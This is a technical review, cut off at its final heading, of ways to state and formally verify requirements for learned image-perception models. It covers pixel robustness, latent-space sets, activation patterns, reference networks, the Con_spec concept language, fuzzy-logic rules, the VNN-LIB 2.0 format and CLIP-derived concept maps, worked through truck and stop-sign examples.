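# Formal verification of specifications for learned perception models, and the limits set by what the models represent

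## What a perception model is and what it means to verify one

A perception model is a neural network that turns sensor data, mostly images, into a label such as "truck" or an estimate of a physical quantity, such as the distance to the car ahead. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written requirement. Engineers have long applied it to conventional software, and over the past decade researchers have extended it to neural networks. Perception models are particularly difficult to verify because people write requirements in words like "wheels", "pedestrian" or "wet road", while the network computes with numbers that have no such names.

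*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) considers a classifier that sorts photographs into cats, dogs, birds, cars and trucks. The paper proposes requiring that, whenever the classifier outputs "truck", the concept "wheels" be more strongly present in the image than the concept "ears", since ears normally belong to animals. A classifier that meets this requirement has at least one sensible basis for its label, while a violation would suggest that the label is based on something else.

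### From pixels to embeddings

The network receives a photograph as a long list of brightness values. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, with three colour values per pixel, the list has 150,528 entries. Stating the truck requirement over this list would require a formula that is true of exactly those lists that show wheels, whether the wheels are in shadow, half hidden or seen from an odd angle, and nobody has such a formula. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) makes the same point about pictures of dogs and cats, and adds that anyone who could write down the definition would probably not need the network.

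Some requirements can be stated in terms of pixels. The most common is robustness, which requires the network to assign the same class to each image in a given set and to every altered version of that image whose pixel differences add up to no more than a small number ε. Stating this requirement takes only a set of images and a measure of distance, with no definition of a dog. A robustness proof shows that the label stays the same under these small changes, but not that the label is correct.

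The way round the pixel problem starts from the structure of the network. Mangal and colleagues cut the classifier f into two parts. The encoder takes the image x and returns a vector of numbers, the embedding. The head takes the embedding and returns one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the output:

f(x) = head(encoder(x))

In a convolutional network, the convolutional layers usually form the encoder and the final, fully connected layers form the head. The two parts can differ greatly in size. In the classifier that Mangal and colleagues analyse, the embedding w has 512 numbers, and the head is a single linear layer, A·w + b, that turns them into ten scores. The head therefore has 5,120 weights and ten constants, and the rest of the network is the encoder.

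Embeddings are useful here because they seem to represent concepts in a simple way. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the hypothesis that a network represents a concept as a direction in its embedding space. If that is right, how strongly the concept of wheels is present in an image depends on how closely the image's embedding points in the wheels direction. This remains a hypothesis, and Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that a given network may entangle concepts so much that no separate direction exists.

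The standard measure of "how closely" is cosine similarity. For two vectors a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

that is, the sum of the products of their entries, divided by the product of their lengths. The result runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction). The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5 and their products sum to 24, so their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Between (3, 4) and (−4, 3) it is 0. Doubling the length of a vector changes nothing.

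### How CLIP puts words to directions

Directions in embedding space are unnamed, but a vision-language model can be used to name them. Such a model places images and texts in one embedding space and scores how well they match. The best-known is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They collected 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text, and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on these pairs. Each training step computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs, then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the more than one billion false ones.

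The trained model can classify images into categories for which it has received no labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The user puts each class name into a sentence, such as "A photo of a truck". The text encoder turns each sentence into a vector, and the image encoder does the same with the image. The model then picks the class whose sentence vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of the 1.28 million training examples. This matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a network trained on those examples.

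The wording of the sentences affects the result. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points on ImageNet by replacing bare class names with the sentence template, and a further 3.5 by averaging the vectors of 80 different templates. Bare class names can also be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet contains both construction cranes and cranes that fly. They also found that the model was weak at some tasks, including counting objects, recognising German traffic signs and judging the distance to the nearest car. These results are for the 2021 model, but they concern the sort of concept that a requirement for a car would mention.

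Mangal and colleagues extend the zero-shot procedure by writing captions about concepts instead of classes, such as "a photo of a metallic object". They use the similarity between an image and such captions as the strength of the concept "metallic" in that image. A function that assigns these strengths is called a concept map, and it defines what the concept words mean in any later proof. An ordinary classifier has no text encoder, so it needs a learned translation from its embedding space into CLIP's.

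### The verification query

With strengths available, the truck requirement becomes a precise statement. Let B be an input region, meaning the set of inputs over which the requirement is to hold. The verification query is then whether the following is true:

for every x in B: if f(x) = truck, then strength(wheels, x) > strength(ears, x)

Any input that the classifier does not label "truck" satisfies the statement automatically. A counterexample is an input in B that the classifier labels "truck" and on which ears is at least as strong as wheels. A verifier is a program that tries to find a counterexample or prove that none exists. In practice, it negates the requirement and searches for a solution to the negation. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the property holds. The search can also end without a result. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks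 Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the format the field now uses to exchange such problems: a condition on the input, a condition on the output, a network and a time limit.

How far a verifier's output can be trusted depends on whether the verifier is sound and complete. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. An incomplete verifier is inconvenient because it sometimes returns "unknown" where a proof was possible, but an unsound one can guarantee a property that is false.

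Many verifiers give up completeness for speed by computing bounds that enclose all of the network's possible outputs but may be wider than necessary. For example, let x lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and let y = x − x. The value of y is always 0, but a method that treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated can conclude only that y lies between −1 and 1, so it cannot prove that y stays below 0.5. *FAME* (2026) states the general rule that if the wide bounds satisfy the property, the network must satisfy it too, and if they do not, the verifier has to return "don't know".

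A test on 5,000 photographs establishes results only for those 5,000, whereas a proof can cover every point in a region. A region defined by a lower and an upper limit on each of 512 embedding entries has 2^512 corners, a number with 155 digits, so any sample can include only a tiny fraction of them. Szász and colleagues point out that a program which searches for counterexamples and reports "true" when it finds none is complete but not sound. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, works largely like this, and its developer calls its positive results "high-confidence but unsound". Testing does have the advantage that test photographs are real, whereas a region defined by numerical limits may be full of points that no camera would produce. The definition that Mangal and colleagues use covers both cases, since B may be a region or a set of test images. If B is a set of test images, the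 query is an ordinary test.

Counterexamples are also easier for an outsider to check than proofs, because anybody can run the network on a claimed counterexample and look at the output. When two tools in the competition disagree, the organisers run this check, and the tool that reported a violation must supply a valid counterexample. A correct result earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, which discourages guessing.

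Verifiers still make errors. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports a trial of seven general software verifiers on 912 neural-network benchmarks, with 900 seconds allowed for each. Most verdicts were inconclusive and about 3% were wrong. Most of the wrong ones were false alarms, but ten declared an unsafe program safe. Szász and colleagues raise the deeper problem that even a correct proof usually concerns an idealised network with exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds. In double precision, for example, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. They built networks with hidden behaviour triggered by such differences, and every verifier they tried missed it. An attacker has to plant such behaviour deliberately. For an honestly built network, the gap between the idealised and deployed versions is probably small, but the guarantee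 still does not strictly cover the program that runs in the car.

Verifying requirements about concepts depends on a further condition, which matters more for what follows than rounding does. Mangal and colleagues state that their verification is sound only relative to the concept map. If the direction labelled "wheels" in fact tracks asphalt, the verifier will produce a correct proof about asphalt, not about wheels.

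### The running example

The case study of Mangal and colleagues uses RIVAL10, a collection of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs, with about 21,000 for training and 5,000 for testing. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) sorted the photographs into ten classes: bird, car, cat, deer, dog, equine, frog, plane, ship and truck. Each image also has yes-or-no labels for 18 attributes, which the case study uses as its concepts. Ten are parts: wheels, wings, a tail, horns, a mane, a beak, ears, floppy ears, a long snout and coloured eyes. The other eight describe how the object looks: tall, long, rectangular, metallic, hairy, patterned, wet, or marked with text.

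Crowd workers assigned the attributes after passing a qualification test. On hidden check images, their labels had an average precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.84, so roughly one mark in five was wrong and one attribute in six went unmarked. Workers then outlined each attribute in the image, which removed some of the false marks. A linear classifier given only the 18 attributes, without the image, picks the right class 93.3% of the time, so the attributes distinguish the classes well.

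The model under verification is a ResNet18, a fairly small convolutional network, with the 512-number embedding and one-layer head already described. Its test accuracy on RIVAL10 is 96.73%, or about 160 errors in 5,000 images. That figure may be too high, because the network was first trained on all of ImageNet, and Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that ImageNet's training data overlap with the RIVAL10 test set. The vision-language model is a version of CLIP called ViT-B/16, whose embeddings also happen to have 512 numbers. As a zero-shot classifier, it reaches 98.79% accuracy.

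A model's high accuracy does not show which parts of an image its labels depend on. Moayeri and colleagues took models that all scored above 90% on RIVAL10 and added noise to either the object or its background. Background noise often harmed predictions for ships and birds more than noise on the object did. This is a good reason for requirements like the one about trucks. The example is limited because the images are ordinary photographs and no vehicle depends on the predictions. Researchers still use ResNet18, CLIP and RIVAL10 together, however, as Canizales and colleagues did in 2026.

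### What coverage can mean

A claim that a verified model has "high coverage" can refer to at least three different percentages, which vary independently, so readers need to know which one is meant.

Concept coverage is the share of the concepts in the requirements that the model represents well enough to use in a specification. Mangal and colleagues do not try to verify concepts that CLIP represents badly, so they attempt no proof of any requirement that depends on one. Region coverage is the share of realistic inputs that fall inside a region where a proof holds. In the running example, the properties held only in small regions. Condition coverage applies to testing and is the share of relevant combinations of operating conditions, such as rain at night or low sun on a wet road, that occur in the test data. The RIVAL10 attributes include nothing about weather or time of day, so they cannot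 be used to calculate it.

A manufacturer might photograph every combination of weather and light and still have a model with no usable concept of a wet road. A proof might also cover nearly every realistic input for a requirement about wheels, while nobody wrote the requirement about pedestrians because the model's concept of a pedestrian was too weak.

The work on a requirement runs in this order:

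1. State the requirement in terms of concepts and give it a logical form.
2. Link each concept to the model's embedding space.
3. Test the links on images, and set aside concepts that fail.
4. Choose an input region and run the verifier.
5. Measure concept, region and condition coverage.
6. Use the result, with its limits, in the safety case for the whole system.

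## Choosing the form of the specification

Researchers have proposed at least six forms for writing requirements for perception models. The forms differ in what they can express, what gives their terms meaning, and how much computation a check takes. An example from *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) helps show these differences. A network f receives the picture from a car's front camera and outputs one of four commands: left, right, accelerate or decelerate. The requirement is that f must output "decelerate" whenever a stop sign appears in the picture. Some forms can state this requirement as it stands, while others can state only a narrower one, for example about particular photographs.

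### Pixel-level robustness

Written for a single image x*, with a distance d and a limit ε, the robustness requirement is:

for every x: if d(x*, x) ≤ ε, then f(x) = f(x*)

Most verification work measures distance by the largest change to any pixel value (the L∞ norm). If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a bound of ε = 0.05 lets every pixel change at once by up to 5% of its range.

For the stop-sign requirement, the user would pick a photograph of a stop sign on which f correctly outputs "decelerate" and require the same output for every image within ε of it. This requirement covers only that photograph and its near copies, and it is connected to stop signs in general only by the user's choice of photograph.

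Proofs around thousands of individual images may not cover new images. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2023) found that neighbourhoods of the training images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, covered 0% of the test images. The largest ε in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05, and any two MNIST images of the same digit lie much further apart than that. For one test image of the digit 1, the closest training image lay at an L∞ distance of 0.53. The network read an altered version of that training image, within a distance of 0.2, as an 8, so no provable neighbourhood of the training image could reach the test image.

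Nearly every verifier supports this form, but checks become slow as ε grows. Geng and colleagues ran Marabou, a widely used verifier, on a network with four layers of 256 neurons. For each of the nine wrong labels, they checked whether the network could assign it to any image within 0.2 of the training image. Marabou found counterexamples for three labels and timed out after ten minutes on each of the other six.

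### Changes of pose and viewpoint

Turning a stop sign by 20 degrees changes thousands of pixels by large amounts. A pixel neighbourhood big enough to include the turned sign would also include many images that no camera could produce. *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (Hanspal and Lomuscio, 2023) instead describes such changes with a latent variable model, which learns to compress images into short vectors and reconstruct images from them. In a well-trained model, moving through the space of these vectors, called the latent space, gradually turns an object or adds glasses to a face. A set of latent vectors can then represent a set of realistic images.

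Earlier work passed such a set through the model's decoder, which produces images, and then through the whole network under test. This was slow because the verifier had to analyze both. It also meant testing the network on reconstructions, which are often blurred. If the decoder could not produce a certain change, the network could appear robust to it.

Hanspal and Lomuscio avoid the decoder with an invertible encoding head, which works as follows:

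1. Cut the network under test into its encoder, which outputs the embedding w, and its head.
2. Attach a small extra network e to the encoder. It turns w into a latent vector z = e(w) of the same length, using only operations that can be undone, so that w = e⁻¹(z).
3. Train e together with a decoder that reconstructs the image from z.
4. Choose a set Z of latent vectors and verify that head(e⁻¹(z)) gives the same label for every z in Z.

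The proof in the last step involves only the inverse of e and the head. A single layer was usually enough for e. The decoder can still turn a counterexample into a picture a person can look at.

Researchers have tried three kinds of set in the latent space. A segment is the straight line between the latent vectors of two images, z₁ + α(z₂ − z₁) with α running from 0 to 1. An axis varies a single latent dimension that has been trained to correspond to a single change, such as rotation. A region is a box of half-width ε around one latent vector, in which every dimension can vary.

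Segments gave the best results. With a ResNet18 classifier for traffic signs at 64 by 64 pixels, the new method proved 96 of 100 segment queries, in about two seconds per proof, and found counterexamples for the other four. The researchers made the images digitally by rotating, scaling and tilting pictures of signs and blending them into city scenes. On photographs of faces at 128 by 128 pixels, the older method with its most detailed decoder settled only 21 of 100 queries, all with counterexamples, and spent more than 800 seconds on a typical unsettled one. The new method proved 95 or 96 of 100 in under two seconds each. Both methods used the same pairs of endpoint images, but each has its own latent space, so the images between the endpoints differ, and efficiency may not explain the whole gap in proofs.

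Regions were far harder to verify. The largest provable ε was 0.01, and it was proved for fewer than 10% of queries. Hanspal and Lomuscio also say that latent models could capture occlusion, but their experiments cover pose, viewpoint and attributes such as beards and glasses.

In this form, what the latent model has learned determines which images count as, for example, "the same sign from another angle". This set may leave out some real views and include some images that show a different change. Hanspal and Lomuscio measure the mismatch but cannot rule it out. A counterexample in the latent space may also fail to fool the network once decoded into an image. For traffic signs, 85% of the decoded counterexamples still fooled the network, compared with 34% for faces. A short search nearby raised these figures to 92% and 100%. The specification is also partly circular, because the encoder of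 the network under test helps define the set on which the network is tested.

A user could require f to output "decelerate" for every latent vector between those of two images, one showing a stop sign from the front and the other showing the same sign from the side. This specification is closer to what a driver would want than a pixel neighbourhood is, but the user still has to choose the two images.

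### Patterns of active neurons

Geng and colleagues responded to the problem of small neighbourhoods by dropping the reference image. In the networks they study, a hidden neuron is active if its value is positive, and it passes that value on. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. An activation pattern lists the neurons that must be active (A) and those that must be inactive (D), and leaves the rest free.

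To find a pattern for the digit 1, they run all training images of that digit through the network and count how often each neuron is active. With a setting of δ = 0.99, a neuron enters A if at least 99% of the images activate it, and D if at most 1% do. The property to prove is then:

for every x: if x follows the pattern for 1, then f(x) = 1

This property has no distance limit, so it covers every possible image of the right size. Marabou proved it. The pattern makes the proof easier because a neuron whose state is known behaves as a linear function, so the verifier does not have to check both of its states.

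Of the 1,135 test images of the digit 1, 959 (84%) follow the pattern. This figure applies only to the digit 1, although the paper's abstract gives it as a figure for MNIST. For each of the other digits, between 71% and 82% of the test images follow the corresponding pattern. Setting δ involves a trade-off. At δ = 1, 99% of the 1s follow the pattern, but so do eight images of other digits, and Marabou found counterexamples even within a distance of 0.2 of one image. At δ = 0.9, only 11% of the 1s follow it.

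The results were weaker on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. There, Geng and colleagues combined each pattern with a pixel neighbourhood and tried to rule out only one wrong label per image. At ε = 0.12 and δ = 0.9, they succeeded for three of seven images.

They suggest that the pattern can be a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1. "Definition" seems too strong a word, since the pattern consists of the network's own neurons and has no meaning outside that network. For the stop-sign requirement, a user could collect labelled images of stop signs, extract their common pattern and prove that every image that triggers it leads to "decelerate". The requirement would not cover stop signs that fail to trigger the pattern, and these are probably most likely to be dirty or half-hidden signs.

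### Reference networks

The stop-sign requirement itself becomes expressible once something in the formula can recognise a stop sign. Xie and colleagues use a second neural network g for this, which receives the same picture and outputs "yes" if it detects one. They call g a specification network, and their language for such requirements is NESAL, the Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language. A NESAL property has a condition on the inputs, a list of networks to run, and a condition on the results:

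{ x₁ = x₂ }
y₁ ← f(x₁) and y₂ ← g(x₂)
{ if y₂ = yes, then y₁ = decelerate }

The first line ensures that both networks receive the same image. The language allows any number of networks, so g can also stand for something other than an object. For example, a specification can include an autoencoder a, a network that has learned to reproduce its training images and usually reproduces unfamiliar ones badly. The condition d(x, a(x)) ≤ ε then restricts a requirement to images that resemble the training data. In a test on handwritten digits, this condition changed the counterexamples from random noise into images that looked like digits, which are much more useful to a developer.

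The specification now defines a stop sign as whatever g detects. If g fails to detect a faded sign, the requirement does not apply to that picture and any output from f is allowed. Xie and colleagues therefore advise training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two do not make the same systematic errors. They also suggest that regulators could supply reference networks for safety-critical products.

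Verification takes a lot of computation because the verifier has to analyse two complete networks, starting from the pixels. For their experiments on German traffic signs, Xie and colleagues shrank the images to 16 by 16 pixels. In the test closest to the stop-sign example, f had three hidden layers of 12 neurons each and g had three of 5 each. The test required f to output a certain type of sign whenever g recognised that type, and the verifier proved this for every network they trained. They believe these proofs were vacuous because, at such a low resolution, g probably never recognised the sign, so the condition never applied. Every other check in the evaluation ended in a counterexample, except one that reached the 30-minute limit. Such vacuous proofs are easy to guard against by first using the verifier to search for any image on which g outputs "yes".

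### The language Con_spec

Con_spec, the language of Mangal and colleagues, replaces the reference network with a concept map. Its grammar fits on one line:

E ::= >(x, con₁, con₂) | predict(x, c) | ¬E | E ∧ E | E ∨ E

An expression E is either one of two basic statements or built from smaller expressions using "not", "and" and "or". An implication "if A then B" is shorthand for ¬A ∨ B. The names con₁ and con₂ come from a fixed list of concepts, and c comes from the list of classes.

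Whether an expression is true depends on the classifier f, the image v that takes the place of x, and the concept map, which Mangal and colleagues write as rep. Given a concept name, rep returns a function from images to numbers. The rules are:

- >(x, con₁, con₂) is true if rep(con₁)(v) is greater than rep(con₂)(v).
- predict(x, c) is true if c is the only class with the highest score in f(v), so a tie makes it false.
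- "Not", "and" and "or" have their usual meanings.

The first basic statement, the strength predicate, compares the strengths of two concepts in an image. If image x has a strength of 0.27 for wheels and 0.18 for ears, then >(x, wheels, ears) is true and >(x, ears, wheels) is false. Con_spec contains no numbers, so a user cannot write that the strength of wheels must exceed 0.25. The user therefore does not have to decide what strength counts as "present", but also has no direct way to state that an image contains wheels.

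Mangal and colleagues fill this gap with a derived predicate, hasCon, which is true if a concept is stronger than every other concept on the list:

hasCon(x, con) := >(x, con, con₁) ∧ >(x, con, con₂) ∧ … for every conᵢ other than con

Taken literally, this would allow an image to contain only one concept. In practice, they therefore compare con only with concepts that do not belong in the image, so the meaning of hasCon depends on which concepts they choose for the comparison.

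With "stop sign" on the list of concepts, the requirement for the car becomes:

hasCon(x, stop sign) ⇒ predict(x, decelerate)

An implication in this direction is meant to prevent missed signs. The opposite direction, as in the earlier requirement that "truck" implies more wheels than ears, is meant to prevent labels that rest on the wrong evidence. Mangal and colleagues tried both but focused on the second in their results. For a safety requirement about stop signs, the direction meant to prevent missed signs matters more.

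Each of these checks took at most a few seconds in the case study, because the head is a single linear layer and the verifier does not have to analyze the encoder. A head with several non-linear layers would require a more powerful solver.

In the case study, the concept strengths come from the embedding of the network under test. This takes less computation than using a separately trained reference network g, but it can miss errors that g might reveal. If the encoder loses a faded stop sign completely, f will probably give the wrong command, but the strength of "stop sign" will also be low. The condition hasCon is then false, so the requirement counts as satisfied, even though g might have detected the sign. The semantics of Con_spec allow rep to be any function from images to numbers, including a separate neural network. A user could therefore use g as rep, but verification would then have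 to cover g as well.

The grammar also limits what a user can write. Each expression concerns one image and contains no positions, counts, distances or times, so a user can express "a stop sign on the right-hand side" only by treating the whole phrase as one concept. CLIP, which is weak on traffic signs, would then have to represent that concept well.

### Rules in fuzzy logic

Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, use an approach that lets specifications refer to positions in the image. They work with object detectors, which draw boxes around the people or vehicles in a picture. They attach a small concept model for each concept, such as "leg" or "wrist", to a hidden layer of the detector. The concept model outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every position in the image and is trained to match labelled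 examples. The detector stays unchanged.

Their main rule is that body parts belong to a person. For each pixel p:

IsBodyPart(p) → there is a pixel q such that IsPerson(q) and CloseBy(p, q)

IsBodyPart(p) is the disjunction of the predicates for eye, arm, wrist, leg and ankle. IsPerson comes from the detector's boxes. A violation suggests that the detector has missed a person with only a leg or an arm visible.

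The concept models output degrees rather than yes or no, so the rule needs versions of "and", "or" and "if … then" that work on numbers. Fuzzy logic provides several. In the table, a and b are the truth values of two statements, and the last column gives the result for a pixel that looks very much like a leg (a = 0.9) where the detector finds little sign of a person (b = 0.2).

| Logic | a and b | a or b | if a then b | Result for a = 0.9, b = 0.2 |
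|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(1, a + b) | min(1, 1 − a + b) | 0.30 |
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | max(1 − a, b) | 0.20 |
| Product | a · b | a + b − a · b | 1 − a + a · b | 0.28 |
| Ordinary logic, threshold 0.5 | both at least 0.5 | at least one at least 0.5 | a below 0.5 or b at least 0.5 | false |

The choice of implication can determine whether a rule appears to be violated. Product logic has a second version, min(1, b/a). For a patch of empty road with a = 0.02 and b = 0.001, this gives 0.05, which looks like a serious violation, while the version in the table gives 0.98. In preliminary experiments, Schwalbe and colleagues found that implications of the second type raised many false alarms for this reason.

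Schwalbe and colleagues tested the rule on two detectors with the COCO collection of everyday photographs, counting an image as faulty if the detector had missed a large enough patch of a person. They measured how well the rule separated faulty images from the rest by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The best versions of the rule reached about 0.70 for the smaller detector, EfficientDet D1, and 0.63 for the larger, Mask R-CNN. Fuzzy logic scored only 0.01 to 0.02 higher than ordinary logic. The researchers describe the result as uncovering a substantial proportion of errors with a single rule, but on these figures the rule gives a useful warning, not a reliable one. When the threshold was strict enough that at least 95% of warnings for the smaller detector were correct, the rule caught only about a tenth of the faulty images.

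The method evaluates a rule on one image at a time and proves nothing about other images, although the paper's title includes the word "verification". But it needs only a single pass through the network, so it can run while the car is driving. The concept model and its labelled examples determine what each term means, and Schwalbe and colleagues acknowledge that biased examples, or a detector that represents a concept poorly, can make the concept outputs wrong.

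The stop-sign requirement would take this form:

(there is a pixel p such that IsStopSign(p)) → Decelerate

Here IsStopSign comes from a concept model attached to f, and Decelerate is f's confidence in that command. A rule could also require the letters S, T, O and P to be close to a detected sign, but Con_spec cannot express that requirement.

### VNN-LIB 2.0, the exchange format

A specification meant for proof has to be in a form that a verifier can read. VNN-LIB is the common file format for verification queries. Version 1.0 allowed only one network with one input and one output, which is enough for pixel robustness but not for a requirement that involves a reference network. Users worked around this by merging several networks into one file, so the network they verified was no longer the one they deployed. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) also report that the old version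 had no exact grammar, so verifiers accepted incompatible variants, and that it had no formal definition of what a query meant.

Version 2.0 lets a query declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs. After a line with the version number, the stop-sign requirement with a reference network might look like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [1,3,64,64])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,4]))
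(declare-network g
  (declare-input U float32 [1,3,64,64])
  (declare-output V float32 [1,2]))
(assert (== X[0,0,0,0] U[0,0,0,0]))
...
(assert (> V[0,1] V[0,0]))
(assert (or (>= Y[0,0] Y[0,3])
            (>= Y[0,1] Y[0,3])
            (>= Y[0,2] Y[0,3])))
```

X and U are the input images of f and g, each with 64 by 64 pixels and three colour values per pixel. The first assertion makes one pair of pixel values equal. The full query would need 12,288 such lines, and limits on the pixel values. The next assertion requires g to score "yes" higher than "no". The last requires at least one other command to score at least as high as "decelerate" (command 3, counting from 0). An image that satisfies all the assertions violates the requirement.

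A query can also declare a hidden value, meaning the output of a layer inside the network, and set conditions on it. Activation patterns need this because they are conditions on hidden neurons. Con_spec also needs it because comparing two concept strengths in the case study reduces to a linear inequality over the entries of the embedding. Two other declarations mark networks as identical, or as having the same structure but different weights. The second helps check that a compressed network still behaves like the original, and a verifier can save work by reusing its results for one network on the other.

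Each input and output now has a numeric type. With the type float32, the query is about the network as it runs on a computer, including rounding. With the type real, whoever writes the query explicitly permits the verifier to assume exact arithmetic and accepts that the result may be unsound for the deployed network. The types make this assumption visible in the query, though they do not close the gap between exact arithmetic and the deployed network.

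Roy and colleagues also used Agda, a program for writing machine-checked proofs, to check the definition of the language for consistency. They report that the teams behind several leading verifiers have committed to the new version and that the organisers planned to use it in the 2026 competition. However, a verifier may support only part of the language and can declare, for example, that it accepts only queries about a single network. A requirement may therefore be easy to write in VNN-LIB 2.0 but impossible to check with any available tool.

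### When each form suits

The resource requirements in the table come from the experiments described above, which used networks of very different sizes, so they are not a ranking.

| Form | Can it state the stop-sign requirement? | What gives the terms meaning | Cost of a check | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-level robustness | No, only for one photograph and its near copies | The chosen photograph and the distance | Rises steeply with ε; often over 10 minutes at ε = 0.2 | Sensor noise and small deliberate changes |
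| Latent-variable sets | No, only for variations of chosen images | The latent variable model | About 2 seconds for a segment with ResNet18 | Changes of pose or appearance that the training data show |
| Activation patterns | No, only for images that trigger a pattern | The network's own neurons and labelled examples | Within 10 minutes for a small digit classifier | Small networks, when a proof should cover many unseen images of a class |
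| Reference networks | Yes, for signs that the reference network detects | A separately trained network | Up to 30 minutes for networks with a few dozen neurons | One important concept with a good independent detector |
| Con_spec | Yes, if the concept map represents stop signs well | The concept map | A few seconds with a linear head | Requirements that relate several concepts to a label |
| Fuzzy rules | Yes, but only for one image at a time | Concept models trained on labelled examples | One pass through the network per image | Monitoring during operation, and rules about parts and positions |

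## Linking each concept to the model's representation

A verifier can compare the strengths of "wheels" and "ears" only if it has a concept map, a function that turns a concept name and an image into a number. Researchers usually build this map either by deriving a direction for each concept from text, using CLIP, or by training a small classifier for each concept on labelled images. The choice affects how much labelling they must do and what a word like "octagon" means in the finished proof.

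### Concept directions from text

Mangal and colleagues use 69 caption templates, such as "a cropped photo of a …" and "a photo containing a … object". They insert the concept name into each template, pass the captions through CLIP's text encoder and average the resulting vectors. If t₁ to tₙ are the caption vectors and g(x) is CLIP's embedding of image x, then:

q = (t₁ + … + tₙ) / n

strength(concept, x) = cos(g(x), q)

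Averaging reduces the influence of any one wording. Suppose two captions about wheels have the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). For an image with the embedding (1, 0), the captions separately give strengths of 0.8 and 0.6. Their mean, (0.7, 0.7), gives a strength of about 0.71.

The same 69 templates serve for both nouns and adjectives, but only six of them produce a grammatical caption for "metallic". The others produce phrases like "a photo of many metallic". Such captions are probably rare in CLIP's training data, so the directions for adjectives may be less precise than those for nouns.

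The method needs no labelled images, and adding a concept takes only a new set of captions. A concept can also be a phrase, such as "red food". *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, 2023) ranked ImageNet classes by their similarity to that phrase. American lobster ranked near the top, and within that class the photographs of uncooked lobsters, which are not red, scored lowest.

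All this assumes that the vector for a word points the same way as the part of an image vector that represents the same thing. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on CLIP and three similar models in *Same Concept, Different Directions*. They extracted recurring directions separately from the embeddings of photographs and of their captions, then looked for image and text directions that tended to be active together. For "baseball", the two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees. For "policeman", it was 0.50, or 60 degrees. Some of this difference may be estimation error, but the directions differed in all four models, even among the pairs most often active together.

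A strength predicate can tolerate part of the mismatch. If all text vectors are shifted from the image vectors in the same way, the shift adds about equally to the strengths of wheels and ears, so their order stays the same. But a shift that differs between concepts could make one concept look stronger than another in nearly every image.

One possible remedy is to adjust the text directions. In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) start from the text vectors of phrases such as "has feathers". They train these vectors to stay close to where they started and to make class predictions computed from the concepts agree with CLIP's own. A weight λ sets the importance of the second aim. On the classes of a 100-class ImageNet subset that they used for training, accuracy was 38% at λ = 0.01 and 70% at λ = 1, against 71% for CLIP itself.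 At λ = 100, unrelated concepts began to appear in the explanations of images. Such a large λ is a poor choice for a specification, because its words have to keep their ordinary meaning.

### The affine map from the vision model to CLIP

The strengths defined so far come from CLIP's image encoder, while the network under verification in the running example is a ResNet18. Using CLIP's strengths directly would force the verifier to analyse two complete image encoders. Mangal and colleagues instead take the ResNet18's own embedding w and translate it into CLIP's space with an affine map:

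z = M·w + d

The strength of a concept is then cos(z, q). The technique comes from Moayeri and colleagues, who found that affine maps work surprisingly well even between networks with very different architectures and training. To find M and d, they pass the same images through both encoders and minimise the average squared distance between the translated embedding and CLIP's:

minimise over M and d: (1/N) · Σ ‖M·encoder(x) + d − g(x)‖²

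The sum runs over the N training images, which need no labels. Each of the 512 entries in CLIP's vector has its own linear regression, with 512 weights and a constant, so the map contains 262,656 numbers. Mangal and colleagues fitted it by gradient descent in 50 passes through the RIVAL10 training images.

Moayeri and colleagues chose affine maps so that the translation would alter the content of the embedding as little as possible. A more flexible map would probably fit better, but it might also learn to recognise concepts by itself, and the strengths would then reflect the map as much as the ResNet18. Because the map is affine, z·q equals w·(Mᵀq) plus a constant, so the text route also ends with a direction, Mᵀq, in the ResNet18's embedding space.

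*Text2Concept*, a shorter account of the same method by Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, reports a test of these directions against human labels, using a ResNet-50 and the RIVAL10 attributes. The area under the ROC curve was 0.8 on average, and 72% of the attributes reached at least 0.75. Given one image with an attribute and one without it, the strength was therefore higher for the image with the attribute about four times in five on average. That is much better than guessing, but many errors would still carry over into a proof that relies on these directions.

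### What an R² of 0.786 leaves unexplained

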